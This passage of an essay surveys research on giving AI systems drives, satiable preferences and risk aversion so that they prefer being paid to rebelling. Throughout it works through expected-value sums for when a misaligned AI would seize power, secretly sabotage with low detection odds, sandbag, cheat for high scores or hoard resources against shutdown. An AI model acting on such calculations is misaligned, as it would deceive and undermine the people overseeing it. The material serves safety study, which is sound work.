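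These models had no built-in homeostatic drive, only a description of one in their instructions. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have drifted because they were copying the pattern of their own earlier replies. Both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones. The paper also shows selected runs without giving an overall failure rate. The runs are still good evidence that a model can recognise a limit, respect it for dozens of steps and then ignore it.

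### Satisfying cheap wants

Training can also give an AI wants that nobody intended, such as a desire for high scores from whatever grades its work. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers satisfy such wants when doing so takes few resources. It compares them to hunger. Almost anyone would lie or steal if that were the only way to eat, so stable societies let people feed themselves honestly. An AI that can get high scores only by cheating has a similar reason to cheat. Developers should therefore give it the scores, unless they catch it undermining their control.

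Developers could find out how much is enough by offering the AI a choice between a guaranteed reward and a 99 per cent chance of whatever easily provided outcome it wants most. If it is indifferent, the guaranteed reward provides 99 per cent of the satisfaction available. If it also thinks the developers are 90 per cent likely to keep their promise, and it has no other unintended wants, it will try to seize control only if it puts its chance of success above 89.1 per cent (0.99 × 0.9).

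An AI with diminishing returns on some wants may still be dangerous if it has others. Redwood Research considers an AI whose unintended wants are 90 per cent easy to satisfy and 10 per cent ambitious. Once developers satisfy the easy ones, only the ambitious ones still direct its behaviour, so it acts much like a fully ambitious AI, except that it has more to lose if someone catches it.

Suppose the satisfied wants are worth 0.9 to the AI, complete power would add 0.1, and the AI would lose everything if caught. Open rebellion is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent. But a secret act of sabotage that adds 0.02, with a 1 per cent chance of discovery, has an expected gain of 0.99 × 0.02 − 0.01 × 0.9, or about 0.011, so the AI would carry it out. When the AI still lacked high scores, it might have spent the time pursuing those instead.

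Satisfied AIs might also stop trying hard. Redwood Research suggests that more training could restore their effort, but warns that it might also cause "hedonic adaptation", so that the old rewards no longer satisfy them. The agent whose habit caught up with its consumption had the same problem. But an AI that no longer needs high scores has less reason to produce work that only looks good, which matters most when people can't easily check the work.

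### Paying an AI not to rebel

An AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible can always use more money and computing power, and so can an AI with almost any other large goal. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse in resources, whatever else they want. If an AI then turns out to be misaligned, with goals its developers did not intend, the developers can pay it to cooperate and let it spend the money on those goals.

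Developers could not realistically offer a risk-neutral AI enough to keep it from rebelling. If the AI has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe, it values rebellion as much as a guaranteed half of the universe. Developers would have to offer more than half, and the AI would have little reason to believe them.

Forethought recommends constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), with the utility function

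u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw).

Here w is the AI's total wealth, including the present value of its future payments, and α measures its risk aversion. With α = 0.01 per dollar, utility is 0 at $0, 0.63 at $100 and 0.99 at about $461, and it stays below 1 at any level of wealth.

Suppose rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of gaining everything and otherwise leaves the AI with nothing. Its expected utility is at most 0.5. If the AI cooperates, it expects to receive a payment of x with a probability of 51 per cent, and otherwise nothing. It therefore prefers to cooperate if

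0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

This requires e^(−0.01x) to be less than 1/51, so x must be more than 100 ln 51, or $393.18. A payment of $394 is therefore enough. If the AI discounts future payments by 10 per cent a year, the developers can pay this as a wage of about 10 cents a day.

More generally, if p is the chance of payment and q the chance of a successful rebellion, the payment must exceed (1/α) ln(p/(p − q)). In the table, q is always 50 per cent.

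| Chance of payment | Payment needed with α = 0.01 | Share of everything a risk-neutral AI would need |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $82 | 56% |
| 60% | $180 | 83% |
| 51% | $394 | 98% |
| 50.1% | $622 | 99.8% |
| 49% | no payment is enough | no payment is enough |

The ceiling on utility makes this possible. With Bernoulli's logarithm, which has no ceiling, a large enough prize would outweigh any payment the developers offered.

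CARA also keeps an AI cautious as it grows richer. Extra wealth multiplies every e^(−αw) by the same number, so it can't change which option is best. An even chance of gaining or losing $50 has a certainty equivalent about $12 below its average, whether the AI has $100 or $1 million. Bernoulli's agent becomes less cautious as it gets richer. A CARA AI is also easier to train, because a trainer can tell which choice is correct without knowing how much wealth the AI thinks it has.

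Developers don't need to hit a precise level of risk aversion. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the payment would be about $3.9 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be a good price for a very capable AI's work. But too much risk aversion can make an AI prefer stealing a small, nearly certain sum to cooperating for a larger, less certain one. Suppose the AI can steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success, or cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394. With α = 0.01, stealing has an expected utility of 0.09 and cooperating 0.50. With α = 0.1, stealing has 0.63 and cooperating 0.51, so the AI steals.

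Forethought expects sophisticated AIs to keep these preferences. The preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. They also withstand the arguments, based on long runs of gambles or many copies of an agent, that can move other risk-averse agents towards risk neutrality.

### An AI that expects to win

Bounded utility makes the AI care mostly about probabilities. This protects developers against rival bidders, since the AI would prefer a 51 per cent chance of $394 from its developers to a 50 per cent chance of the universe from someone else. But developers also can't make up for a lack of trust by paying more. If an AI thinks it has a 99 per cent chance of taking over, $471 is enough to dissuade it when it puts the chance of payment at 99.9 per cent, but no amount is enough when it puts that chance at 98 per cent.

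Forethought accepts that an extremely powerful AI might rebel for this reason. It hopes to make deals with less powerful systems first, paying them to reveal their real goals and help make later systems safe. These systems would have reason to doubt that a rebellion would succeed, since an apparent opportunity might be a test. They would also know that developers could easily afford the payments, and could check whether developers had kept earlier promises.

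The plan therefore gives people time, and its success depends on how they use it. It also depends on the AI's estimates, because an overconfident AI could turn down a good deal and rebel even though the rebellion would probably fail.

### Would a cautious AI do useful work?

Forethought argues that a risk-averse AI need not be too cautious with a company's money, because the AI is risk-averse only about its own resources and the company can choose how the AI's pay depends on results. Hedge funds do this with traders, who are usually more cautious with their own wealth than the fund wants them to be with its investments.

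Suppose the company wants the AI to maximise expected profit. It can set the AI's pay so that each million dollars of profit adds 0.2 to the AI's utility, again with α = 0.01.

| Profit | AI's utility | Total pay | Extra pay for the last million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.2 | $22.31 | $22.31 |
| $2 million | 0.4 | $51.08 | $28.77 |
| $3 million | 0.6 | $91.63 | $40.55 |
| $4 million | 0.8 | $160.94 | $69.31 |

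The AI is now indifferent between a sure profit of $2 million and an even chance of $4 million or nothing. It is risk-neutral about the company's profit, although it values a gamble on its own pay that averages $80.47 at only $51.08. The company can't reward a profit of $5 million under this rule, because no payment raises the AI's utility to 1. It must choose a scale on which the largest possible profit corresponds to a utility below 1.

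A second worry is that an AI will work less as it gets richer. With α = 0.01, an extra dollar adds 0.009 to its utility when it has $10, and less than a millionth when it has $1,000. Forethought responds that these differences describe the AI's choices among gambles, not how hard it will work. This formalist view of utility is correct as long as effort doesn't lower the AI's utility, but if effort lowers it even slightly, a rich AI will stop working for small payments. Forethought therefore suggests training AIs to work equally hard at every level of wealth.

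Payment can also discourage sandbagging, or deliberately doing poor work. Suppose a safety task would reduce the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50 to 49 per cent. A risk-neutral AI would want almost 2 per cent of the universe in return for doing the task properly, while the CARA agent would do it for $1.99.

However, this works only if someone can tell good work from bad. For research that people can't yet judge, Forethought suggests audits, debates between AIs, or paying the AI once the work can be evaluated. If the AI discounts by 10 per cent a year, the developers would have to pay about $633 five years later to match the $394. Delayed payment gives the AI a reason to do good research if it expects people to eventually recognise good research and still honour the promise.

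### Fear of catastrophe

CARA utility has an upper bound but no lower bound. Forethought illustrates this with an AI that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones, and whose utility depends on the number of blue minus the number of red. With α = 0.01, ending up with 2,000 red paperclips has a utility of about −485 million. The AI would give up an almost certain gain of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of that outcome.

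Such an AI might seize power to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that 2,000 red paperclips will appear, and that only a successful takeover would prevent this. A rebellion with even odds of success would reduce the risk to 10 per cent. If the AI cooperates, the risk stays at 20 per cent, but in 51 per cent of those cases it receives $394 and makes 394 blue paperclips. A cooperating AI therefore faces a 9.8 per cent chance of the full catastrophe and a 10.2 per cent chance of a slightly milder one.

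The milder catastrophe has 1,606 more red paperclips than blue, an improvement of only 394 on the full catastrophe, but this utility curve makes it about 51 times less bad. A 10.2 per cent chance of it so counts as only about a 0.2 per cent chance of the full catastrophe. The total is just under 10 per cent, so the AI narrowly prefers to cooperate.

This reply assumes that the AI can still spend its money in a catastrophe. If the AI could spend it only half the time, cooperation would be equivalent to a 15 per cent chance of the full catastrophe, and the AI would rebel. A disaster that destroyed banks, factories or the AI itself could easily have this effect.

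The same condition limits which instructions the AI will follow. If it expects to receive and spend its payment in 90 per cent of catastrophes, it will obey an instruction that multiplies the risk of catastrophe by up to about 10. To tolerate a thousandfold increase, it would have to expect to receive and spend the payment in more than 99.9 per cent of catastrophes. Forethought concedes that some instructions could increase a very small risk that much.

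It therefore advises against giving CARA to an AI whose only goal is human welfare, since such an AI might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate. It favors combining CARA with instruction-following. An AI built that way would count its own serious disobedience as a catastrophe, which it could best avoid by obeying.

### Making payments track reward

Developers could train risk aversion directly, by offering an AI small gambles and rewarding the choices a CARA agent would make. Forethought also proposes a method that works alongside ordinary reinforcement learning, called Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning. It uses the same rule as the profit scheme, with reward in place of profit. Without discounting, an AI that already has A dollars and earns a reward of r receives

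P = (1/α) ln(1/(1 − βre^(αA))),

where β sets the scale. This payment raises the AI's utility by exactly βr. The increases telescope, so its final utility is its initial utility plus β times its total reward. Whatever behaviour earns the most reward on average therefore also gives the highest expected CARA utility. The AI sees each payment as it arrives, and ordinary training pushes it towards behaving as a CARA agent would. The trainer doesn't need to know what probabilities the AI assigns to anything.

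The method can't teach risk aversion in tasks that an AI can only pass or fail, because every agent that prefers more money will maximise its chance of passing. Forethought suggests letting the AI bet on its own success, which creates more than two possible payments.

Because the reward exactly matches the utility, an AI that cared only about reward would behave the same throughout this training as one that cared about the money. The developers therefore can't tell from the training scores which kind they have built, although the two could act very differently when offered money without any reward.

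### Can language models learn this caution?

OpenAI's recent models have become less cautious without such training. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, gave models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. The average certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which the researchers count as risk-neutral. They attribute the trend to newer models calculating expected values more often. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose.

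These results give little reason to expect that more capable models will become risk-averse by themselves. But they don't show that a model would gamble on seizing power, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict what it does as an agent.

Developers also can't safely train an AI on real chances to take over the world, so they have to train it on small gambles and hope that its caution carries over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether it does in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They used prizes of at most $100 to train the model to choose as a CARA agent would, then offered it imaginary prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. The safe option stood for cooperation and the risky one for rebellion.

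| Method | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| No training | 2% |
| Worked examples of risk-averse answers | 70% |
| Worked examples, some with tied options | 70% |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs | 39% |

The improvement is large, and Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in other models. But a 70 per cent rate is far too low for a safeguard. If an AI had ten independent opportunities to rebel and a 70 per cent chance of cooperating in each, it would cooperate in all ten less than 3 per cent of the time.

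The astronomical test is also easier than it looks, because at such stakes a CARA agent usually prefers the option less likely to end badly. One medium-stakes question already works this way. The model has $70,000 and can accept either a 14 per cent chance of losing it all, otherwise gaining $28,000, or a 22 per cent chance of losing it all, otherwise gaining $890,000. The second option is worth about $665,000 more on average, but the CARA agent takes the first. A model could answer correctly by comparing 14 with 22, without having learned anything about diminishing returns.

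Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to teach a more general disposition. They wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four models to respond as if they had always been given such a description. The training used open-ended decisions and no menus of numerical gambles. They then changed the form of the test, for example by replacing numerical probabilities with words such as "likely" or making the model act through a software tool.

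On these altered tests, the best character-trained versions of two Qwen models made the right choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained with the earlier methods. On two Gemma models, the earlier methods did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious and turned down every favourable gamble in a test of close decisions.

The one consistent side effect of character training was that all four models came to favour immediate rewards more. That could make it harder to pay them later for work that people can't yet judge. An AI that discounts by 10 per cent a year would accept $633 in five years instead of $394 now, but one that discounts by 50 per cent would want nearly $3,000.

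## Do diminishing returns survive a sum over time?

Forethought applies its utility curve to everything an AI will ever own, whereas drives work over shorter periods. A second dinner is worth little right after the first, but as much as the first if the agent can keep it until tomorrow. An agent built to add up the utility of each moment can therefore avoid diminishing returns by saving.

### Spreading a stock over many moments

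Let an agent get utility 1 − e^(−c) from using c units of a resource in one moment. One unit is worth 0.63, and no amount is worth more than 1. The agent has a stock W to use over T moments, and it gives them all equal weight. Since returns diminish within each moment, it does best to use W/T in every one, and the stock is worth

V(W) = T(1 − e^(−W/T)).

When c is small, 1 − e^(−c) is almost equal to c. As T grows, each moment's share, W/T, shrinks, so V(W) approaches T × W/T = W. The agent then values its stock almost in proportion to the stock's size, so it cares little about risk.

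Now offer the agent an even chance of 100 units or nothing, which pays out before the agent uses any. The certainty equivalent x satisfies V(x) = V(100)/2, which gives

x = T ln(2/(1 + e^(−100/T))).

| Moments | Utility of 100 units | Certainty equivalent of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 63.2 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 95.2 | 48.8 |
| Risk-neutral agent | 100 | 50 |

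With one moment to live, the agent would swap the gamble for 0.7 units. With 1,000 moments, it would want nearly the gamble's average, even though its utility function at each moment is the same. This is because V is a CARA function with α = 1/T, multiplied by a constant, so an agent with ten times as many moments is one tenth as risk-averse in resources.

Satiation weakens in the same way. A body that uses 2 units of food a day needs 2 units to stay at its set point for a day, 730 for a year and about 73,000 for a century. The agent wants more because it is providing for more days, even if its set point doesn't rise the way it does when a habit catches up with consumption.

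Some kinds of caution don't fade as the number of moments grows. If the utility of each moment is Bernoulli's logarithm, the stock's total utility is T ln(W/T) = T ln W − T ln T. Changing T only scales and shifts ln W, so an even chance of $50 or $150 is still worth $86.60, however long the agent takes to spend it. But Bernoulli's curve has no ceiling, and Forethought's plan needs one. When an agent adds up T moments, any ceiling on the utility of one moment becomes T times as high.

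### Discounting and copying

An impatient agent gains less from spreading its resources over time. With a discount factor δ, a fully satisfied moment t steps away is worth δᵗ, so no stock is worth more than 1/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.99 the limit is 100, as though the agent had only 100 moments to fill. Even if it lives forever, it values a 50% chance of 100 units the same as about 35 units for certain, and a 50% chance of the whole universe the same as only about 140.

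The protection this gives depends on how quickly the drive returns. A discount rate of 10 per cent a year is less than 0.03 per cent a day. For an agent that needs satisfying once a day, the discounted total is therefore limited to the value of about 3,830 satisfied days, so the agent could still gain a lot from ambitious plans.

Adding copies of an agent has much the same effect as adding moments. If the agent sums utility over all its copies, N copies with T moments each are equivalent to one agent with NT moments. A thousand copies that live for one moment each would value the even chance of 100 units at 48.8. Discounting doesn't limit this effect, because the copies can all use their resources at once.

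If the agent can also use its stock to make copies, its diminishing returns disappear. Suppose creating each copy takes 1 unit. The agent's best plan is then to give every copy about 1.15 further units and make as many copies as its stock allows. Doubling the stock doubles the number of copies and the utility, so the agent values an even chance of 100 units the same as a certain 50.

This assumes that the agent adds up its copies' satisfaction, but copies could care about one another in other ways. Forethought considers copies that each care only about their own resources, in which case developers would have to pay every copy 10 cents a day. If the copies instead care equally about resources going to any of them, Forethought concludes that paying one is enough, because a single utility curve applies to their combined resources. Developers may not know which kind they have built, so Forethought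 recommends paying them all.

### One curve over the whole history

*Temporal Risk Aversion and Asset Prices* (Van den Heuvel, 2008) describes a choice that shows whether an agent's curve applies to each moment or to the whole history. An agent that lives for two days chooses between two gambles. The first gives it either 1 unit each day or 3 units each day, with equal chances. The second gives it 1 unit on one day and 3 on the other, with the order decided by a coin toss. An agent that adds up daily utilities is indifferent, even though only the first gamble could leave it poor on both days, because both gambles offer an even chance of 1 or 3 on each day.

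An agent with utility 1 − e^(−(c₁ + c₂)), where c₁ and c₂ are the amounts consumed on the two days, prefers the second gamble, which is worth 0.982 to it, to the first, which is worth 0.931. Van den Heuvel calls this preference temporal risk aversion. An agent has it when more consumption on one day reduces the value of an extra unit on the other.

His own utility function adds up the utilities of all periods and then applies a second curve to the total. Risk aversion over a single period can therefore differ from risk aversion over a lifetime. If these would be γ and α, and the agent consumes the same amount in each of n periods without discounting, its risk aversion towards a gamble in one period is

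γ + (α − γ)/n.

With γ = 0.5, α = 10 and 100 periods, this is about 0.6, below Bernoulli's 1. The agent readily takes risks with one day's consumption, but its risk aversion is 10 for a gamble that raises or lowers every day's consumption together. Seizing power is such a gamble, so a curve over the whole history makes the agent cautious about the gambles that matter most for safety.

The price of an AI's cooperation depends greatly on whether the curve covers its entire future or each day separately. In Forethought's example, an AI with a 50 per cent chance of taking over, and a 51 per cent chance of receiving what its developers promise, wants a little over $393 for its entire future. Suppose the same curve, with α = 0.01, applies to each day's spending instead. A successful rebel can satisfy itself fully every day, so rebellion is worth 0.5 a day. A wage of x is worth 0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x))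 a day, which is more than 0.5 only if x is above $393.18. The developers would then have to pay about $393 every day, or roughly $143,500 a year. If the AI discounts by 10 per cent a year, this has a present value of about $1.5 million.

That could still be a reasonable price for a very capable AI's work, and the price falls if the AI trusts its developers more. For an AI that is 90 per cent sure of being paid, it is about $81 a day. The protection remains, though it has become much more expensive.

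It can vanish if rebellion also brings more days. The calculation assumes that a paid AI and a successful rebel would run for equally long and value each day in the same way. If the rebel could run for 2 per cent longer, rebellion would be worth 0.5 × 1.02 = 0.51 for each day of the paid AI's life, and no wage could beat it. Even an AI that discounts by 10 per cent a year would have to expect more than 41 years of pay before any wage could outweigh a rebel's unlimited future. The same problem arises if a rebel could run more copies. Applying the curve to the whole history avoids the problem, because the ceiling stays at 1 however many days or copies there are.

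When a utility curve applies to the whole history, the agent usually has to take its past consumption into account. Van den Heuvel points out that its preferences would otherwise be dynamically inconsistent. CARA is an exception, because past consumption, like existing wealth, only rescales the utilities of the agent's remaining options. The agent can therefore forget what it has already received and still keep to its plans. But for the same reason, no amount of past pay satisfies it, and developers must always leave it about $393 of future pay to lose.

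### Samuelson's lunch bet

Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), describes offering his lunch colleagues a coin-toss bet in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One of them refused, saying that he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take 100 such bets. The law of averages seemed to favor him, since 100 bets gain $5,000 on average. He would come out ahead if he won at least 34 of them, so his chance of losing money was only about 0.04 per cent.

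Samuelson argued that this was a mistake for anyone who maximises expected utility and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth that the series could lead to. After 99 bets, such a person would decline the last one whatever had happened so far, so 100 bets are worse for them than 99. By the same reasoning, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to none. The small chance of losing money overall isn't enough to justify the series, because the losses can be very large. Samuelson also showed that someone who always chooses the option more likely to leave them better off can prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

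A CARA agent fits his theorem because its attitude to a bet never depends on its wealth. With α = 0.01, one of these bets has a certainty equivalent of −$35.54, so the agent would pay up to $35.54 to avoid it. Each independent bet multiplies the expected value of e^(−αw) by the same factor, so the certainty equivalents add up, to −$3,554 for a hundred bets.

Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $2 against $1. That would have divided the risk, whereas asking for 100 full-sized bets added to it. Any smooth utility curve is nearly straight over a small enough range, so anyone who maximises expected utility will accept a favourable bet once it is small enough. Insurance also works by dividing risk. A company that insures twice as many ships doubles its possible losses, and each of its owners becomes safer only because more owners share them.

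An agent that adds up its utility over time divides its risks in this way, with each future moment bearing a small part of every gain or loss, like an owner of the insurance company. If the CARA agent's curve applies to each day and the agent can spread the result of one $200-to-$100 bet over 100 days, the bet's certainty equivalent rises from −$35.54 to +$48.87. Samuelson's theorem therefore doesn't imply that an agent will be cautious when its curve applies separately to each day.

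### Long runs and many copies

Samuelson warned in a footnote that his theorem might not hold for someone who would accept the single bet when richer. Philosophers have since used this gap to argue that risk aversion makes little difference in practice. Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* sets out the argument. People make many risky decisions, and a rational person should judge each one by the best plan for all of them together. Over a long enough series, the average result almost certainly comes close to its expected value. The best plan is therefore to choose the option with the highest expected value each time, as a risk-neutral person would.

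In his example, a donor can cure one person of blindness for certain or take a one-in-100 chance of curing 101 people. With utility ln(v + 1), where v is the number of people cured, a donor facing this choice once prefers the certain cure. If the donor makes the same choice 10,000 times, always gambling has an expected utility of about 9.22, compared with 9.21 for always choosing the certain cure. The preference switches to gambling at around 5,060 repetitions. If utility is the square root of v, it switches at about 2,540.

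An agent with a history utility already judges whole plans, so this argument applies to it without any extra principle of rationality. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, makes a similar argument against Buchak's theory, which allows for risk aversion by giving extra weight to worse outcomes. She concludes that people who judge extended courses of action by this theory will act almost as ordinary expected utility theory recommends.

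Wilkinson presents a theorem that enough repetitions lead to risk-neutral choices whenever an agent's absolute risk aversion steadily rises or falls with its wealth. The theorem is too general. A counterexample is an agent whose utility is the sum of two CARA functions, one with α = 0.01 and the other with α = 0.02. This agent becomes less risk-averse as it grows richer, but an agent with either function alone would reject the lunch bet at every level of wealth, so this agent does too. By Samuelson's argument, it therefore rejects every series of such bets.

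Whether someone accepts a long series of bets depends on how good and how bad the extreme outcomes can be. According to Whelan (2024), *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, Ross (1999), *Adding Risks*, found that people will accept a long enough series if there is a limit to how much utility they can lose and none to how much they can gain. The donor meets both conditions, since nobody can cure fewer than zero people and the donor's utility rises without limit. Whelan finds that people for whom losing everything would be infinitely bad are often less willing to accept longer series. In one of his cases, utility is −1/w at wealth w. Someone with this utility and $410 would accept the lunch bet once but not twice. To accept 11 bets, the person would need $1,103, although this is mostly because losing all 11 would cost $1,100.

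Copies of an agent can raise the same difficulty without repetition over time. Suppose thousands of copies each face an independent gamble, and each cares about the total. Every copy might prefer that they all gamble, even though it would refuse if it were the only one. They could agree to gamble, or each could gamble because it expects the others to reason as it does. Forethought worries that many kinds of risk-averse AI would reason their way to risk neutrality like this. This is one reason it chose CARA, under which an agent that rejects each of several independent gambles alone also rejects them together.

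These arguments weaken an AI's reasons for caution about small gambles more than its reasons for caution about seizing power. Wilkinson shows that even with a billion small gambles ahead of it, a moderately risk-averse agent would not be justified in taking a gamble with high enough stakes. An attempt to take over the world has about the highest stakes possible, and the AI could hardly repeat it thousands of times. If its copies all took part in the same attempt, their gambles would also not be independent.

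A common version of the long-run argument is that young investors can take more risks because they have time to recover from losses. *Horizon Length and Portfolio Risk* (Gollier and Zeckhauser, 2002) examines this argument for people who care only about their final wealth. If riskless savings earn no interest and people can trade freely in every risk, a longer horizon leads to more risk-taking only when absolute risk tolerance, the inverse of absolute risk aversion, rises faster and faster with wealth. A CARA investor's risk tolerance is constant, so future opportunities to invest don't affect today's choice.

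Interest makes a CARA investor more cautious. At 5 per cent a year, a dollar lost today means $2.65 less in 20 years, so the investor treats today's gambles as if they were 2.65 times as large. Forethought's AI doesn't become more cautious in this way, because its wealth includes future payments at their present value.

### Staying satisfied

An agent that has everything it needs may still want to keep things that way. Keramati and Gutkin's farsighted agent, for example, minimises its future drives as well as its present one, so it has a reason to store food when it isn't hungry. How much an agent stores depends on the dangers it expects.

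Suppose an AI needs electricity and loses 1 unit of utility for every day without it. Half of all power cuts last at least one day, a quarter at least two days, an eighth at least three, and so on. If the AI expects 100 power cuts and can recharge its battery after each, the kth day of reserve adds 100/2ᵏ to its expected utility. This never falls to zero, so the AI would always like a larger battery. But if building each day of reserve lowers utility by 0.01, the AI stops at 13 days. If it will run for 1,000 times as long, and so expects 100,000 cuts, it stops at 23 days.

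The AI builds a far larger reserve if long power cuts are more common. Suppose that half of all cuts still last at least one day, but a third last at least two days, a quarter at least three, and one in k + 1 at least k. The AI that expects 100 cuts now builds nearly 10,000 days of reserve, and the one that expects 100,000 builds nearly 10 million. Precautions are therefore modest when the chance of a disaster falls quickly with its size. Opponents make such a quick fall less likely, since they can keep up an attack until the reserve runs out. These opponents could include people who might switch the AI off.

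AI safety writers disagree over whether this makes agents with drives as dangerous as single-minded maximisers. Those who favour drives say that drives make an agent predictable. A thirsty agent may betray someone who stands between it and water, but its partners can see when that is likely. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible could cooperate for decades and then turn on its partners because it forecasts a 0.01 per cent gain in the distant future. People already deal successfully with landlords who want enough money for a comfortable life and with governments that want enough votes to stay in office.

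Critics reply that an agent that tries to reduce its chance of ever being out of balance is still a maximiser, because it can always try to make that chance smaller. An agent that doesn't try, they argue, won't be very capable, because a powerful agent has to be able to shape distant events.

Defenders of drives see a third possibility, in which the agent plans ahead but still has a stopping point. It acts when it predicts trouble and stops once its forecast is acceptable, for instance when the chance of running short is below 1 per cent.

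This answer works for an agent with drives, but the rule is lost when the agent is recast as having a fixed utility. Below the limit, the agent is indifferent between a 0.1 per cent and a 0.9 per cent chance of running short. Mixing each chance equally with a 1.5 per cent chance gives 0.8 and 1.2 per cent. The agent prefers the first mixture, because only the second is above the limit. This violates the independence axiom, so no utility over whether the agent runs short can represent these preferences. An engineer who rebuilds the agent as an expected utility maximiser has to give running short a fixed disutility instead. The rebuilt agent will give up something else to reduce a 0.9 per cent chance to 0.1 per cent whenever the sacrifice is small enough.

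The engineer could keep the limit by adding the agent's forecast to the history and penalising each moment when the forecast exceeds 1 per cent. But the agent could then avoid the penalty by making its forecasts less accurate.

The critics also argue that competition will favour maximisers. Predictable drives make an agent a good partner, but they also let an opponent who knows which signals switch them on and off manipulate the agent. Agents that try hardest to survive should become the most common. An agent that tolerates a 1 per cent chance of failure every year has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century, while one that reduces its yearly risk to 0.1 per cent has a 90 per cent chance.

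Defenders answer that an opponent can also exploit the gaps in a maximiser's picture of the world. They add that an agent can survive without a further unlimited goal, and that others will be more willing to trade with an agent they can predict. A maximiser could imitate such an agent and break its promises only when a rare opportunity arose. But defenders doubt that training would produce such patience, since rare opportunities would seldom affect the agent's rewards.

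The argument about survival is the critics' strongest, but it assumes that gathering resources makes an agent safer. If people shut down AI systems that hoard power or money, an AI that wants to keep running has a reason not to hoard them. A cautious AI would then show restraint for as long as people can detect hoarding and stop it.

An AI might also want control to make the future more predictable. Forethought considers an AI that spends its pay on paperclips. Its small purchases could affect which people meet and have children, and so change how many paperclips the world makes centuries later. Cooperation would then be a gamble with an enormous range of outcomes, whereas a successful takeover would let the AI set the number of paperclips.

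The added uncertainty barely raises the price of cooperation for a CARA agent. In Forethought's example, where a successful takeover yields 1,000 paperclips, the AI wants enough money for 392.95 paperclips without the added uncertainty and 393.18 with unlimited uncertainty. A failed rebel faces the same uncertain future as a cooperative AI, but without any pay. Rebellion fails half the time, while a cooperative AI goes unpaid only 49 per cent of the time, so cooperation remains slightly better. This result does not apply to an AI that adds up its utility day by day, because the calculation uses a single utility curve over the total.

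### Agents that stop when their resources run out

The possibility of running out of resources can change an agent's attitude to risk even if it has no drives and its utility rises in a straight line. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that repeatedly choose between actions with uncertain rewards. Each agent's rewards increase or reduce its budget. If the budget reaches zero, the agent stops and can earn nothing more. Its only goal is to collect the largest total reward by a fixed date.

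The agent has a reason to protect its budget, because survival brings future rewards. But it also has a reason to take risks, because it cannot lose more than it has and can ignore the part of a large loss that exceeds its budget. Jarne Ornia and colleagues proved that an agent with a large enough budget chooses the action with the highest average reward. When its budget is small, the agent tends to play safe if it has a long time left and to take big risks if it has little time left.

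They illustrate this with an AI assistant whose budget is a user's satisfaction. If satisfaction falls to zero, the user ends the conversation. The assistant can choose from three responses.

| Response | Possible changes in satisfaction | Average | Average with a budget of 10 and one round left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
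| Give an extreme answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best on average. But with a budget of 10 and one round left, the assistant can lose at most 10, so the extreme answer becomes the most attractive. The user bears the rest of the damage. When many rounds remain, an assistant with a small budget asks for more detail until it has built up enough satisfaction to take a risk. In one comparison, it stopped choosing the risky response between 100 and 200 rounds.

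Larger penalties don't solve the problem, because changing −100 to −1,000 makes no difference to an assistant that can lose only 10. The designers can instead reward a safe alternative. In the last round, asking for more detail would have to earn more than 9 points instead of 1. If every available action can lead to the outcome the designers want to prevent, there may be no reward that rules it out.

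These mathematical results assume perfectly rational agents that know their odds and depend on a single resource, so they don't show how often real AI systems behave this way. They do show that fear of running out produces a different kind of caution from CARA. A CARA agent is equally cautious at every level of wealth, while these agents return to risk neutrality once they are rich. Near the end of their time, with little left to lose, they gamble much as the starving bird does at dusk. An AI that expects its developers to replace it tomorrow could be in the same position, unless they have promised it something it would still value afterward.

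## Would a farsighted agent keep its own drives?

The agents discussed so far could satisfy or tolerate their drives but not rewrite them. An AI that can edit its own code, or build another AI, may be able to. Whether it would want to rewrite them depends on a choice that we may not be able to infer from its earlier behaviour.

Suppose someone offers the food-and-rest agent a pill that will permanently end its hunger without feeding it, an hour before its four hours of eating and resting begin. After taking the pill, the agent would never choose to eat. As in the earlier version with a hunger penalty, a meal is worth as many points as the agent's current hunger, an hour of rest is worth 2.5 points, and each unit of hunger subtracts half a point per hour.

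We can score a history by the hunger the agent feels at the time, or by today's rule, under which hunger equals the number of hours since the last meal, whatever the agent feels. As long as nobody interferes with the agent's hunger, it follows today's rule, so the two scores match for every history, but they differ once the agent can take the pill.

| | Best score without the pill | Score with the pill |
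|---|---|---|
| Four hours, by felt hunger | 7 | 10 |
| Four hours, by today's rule | 7 | 5 |
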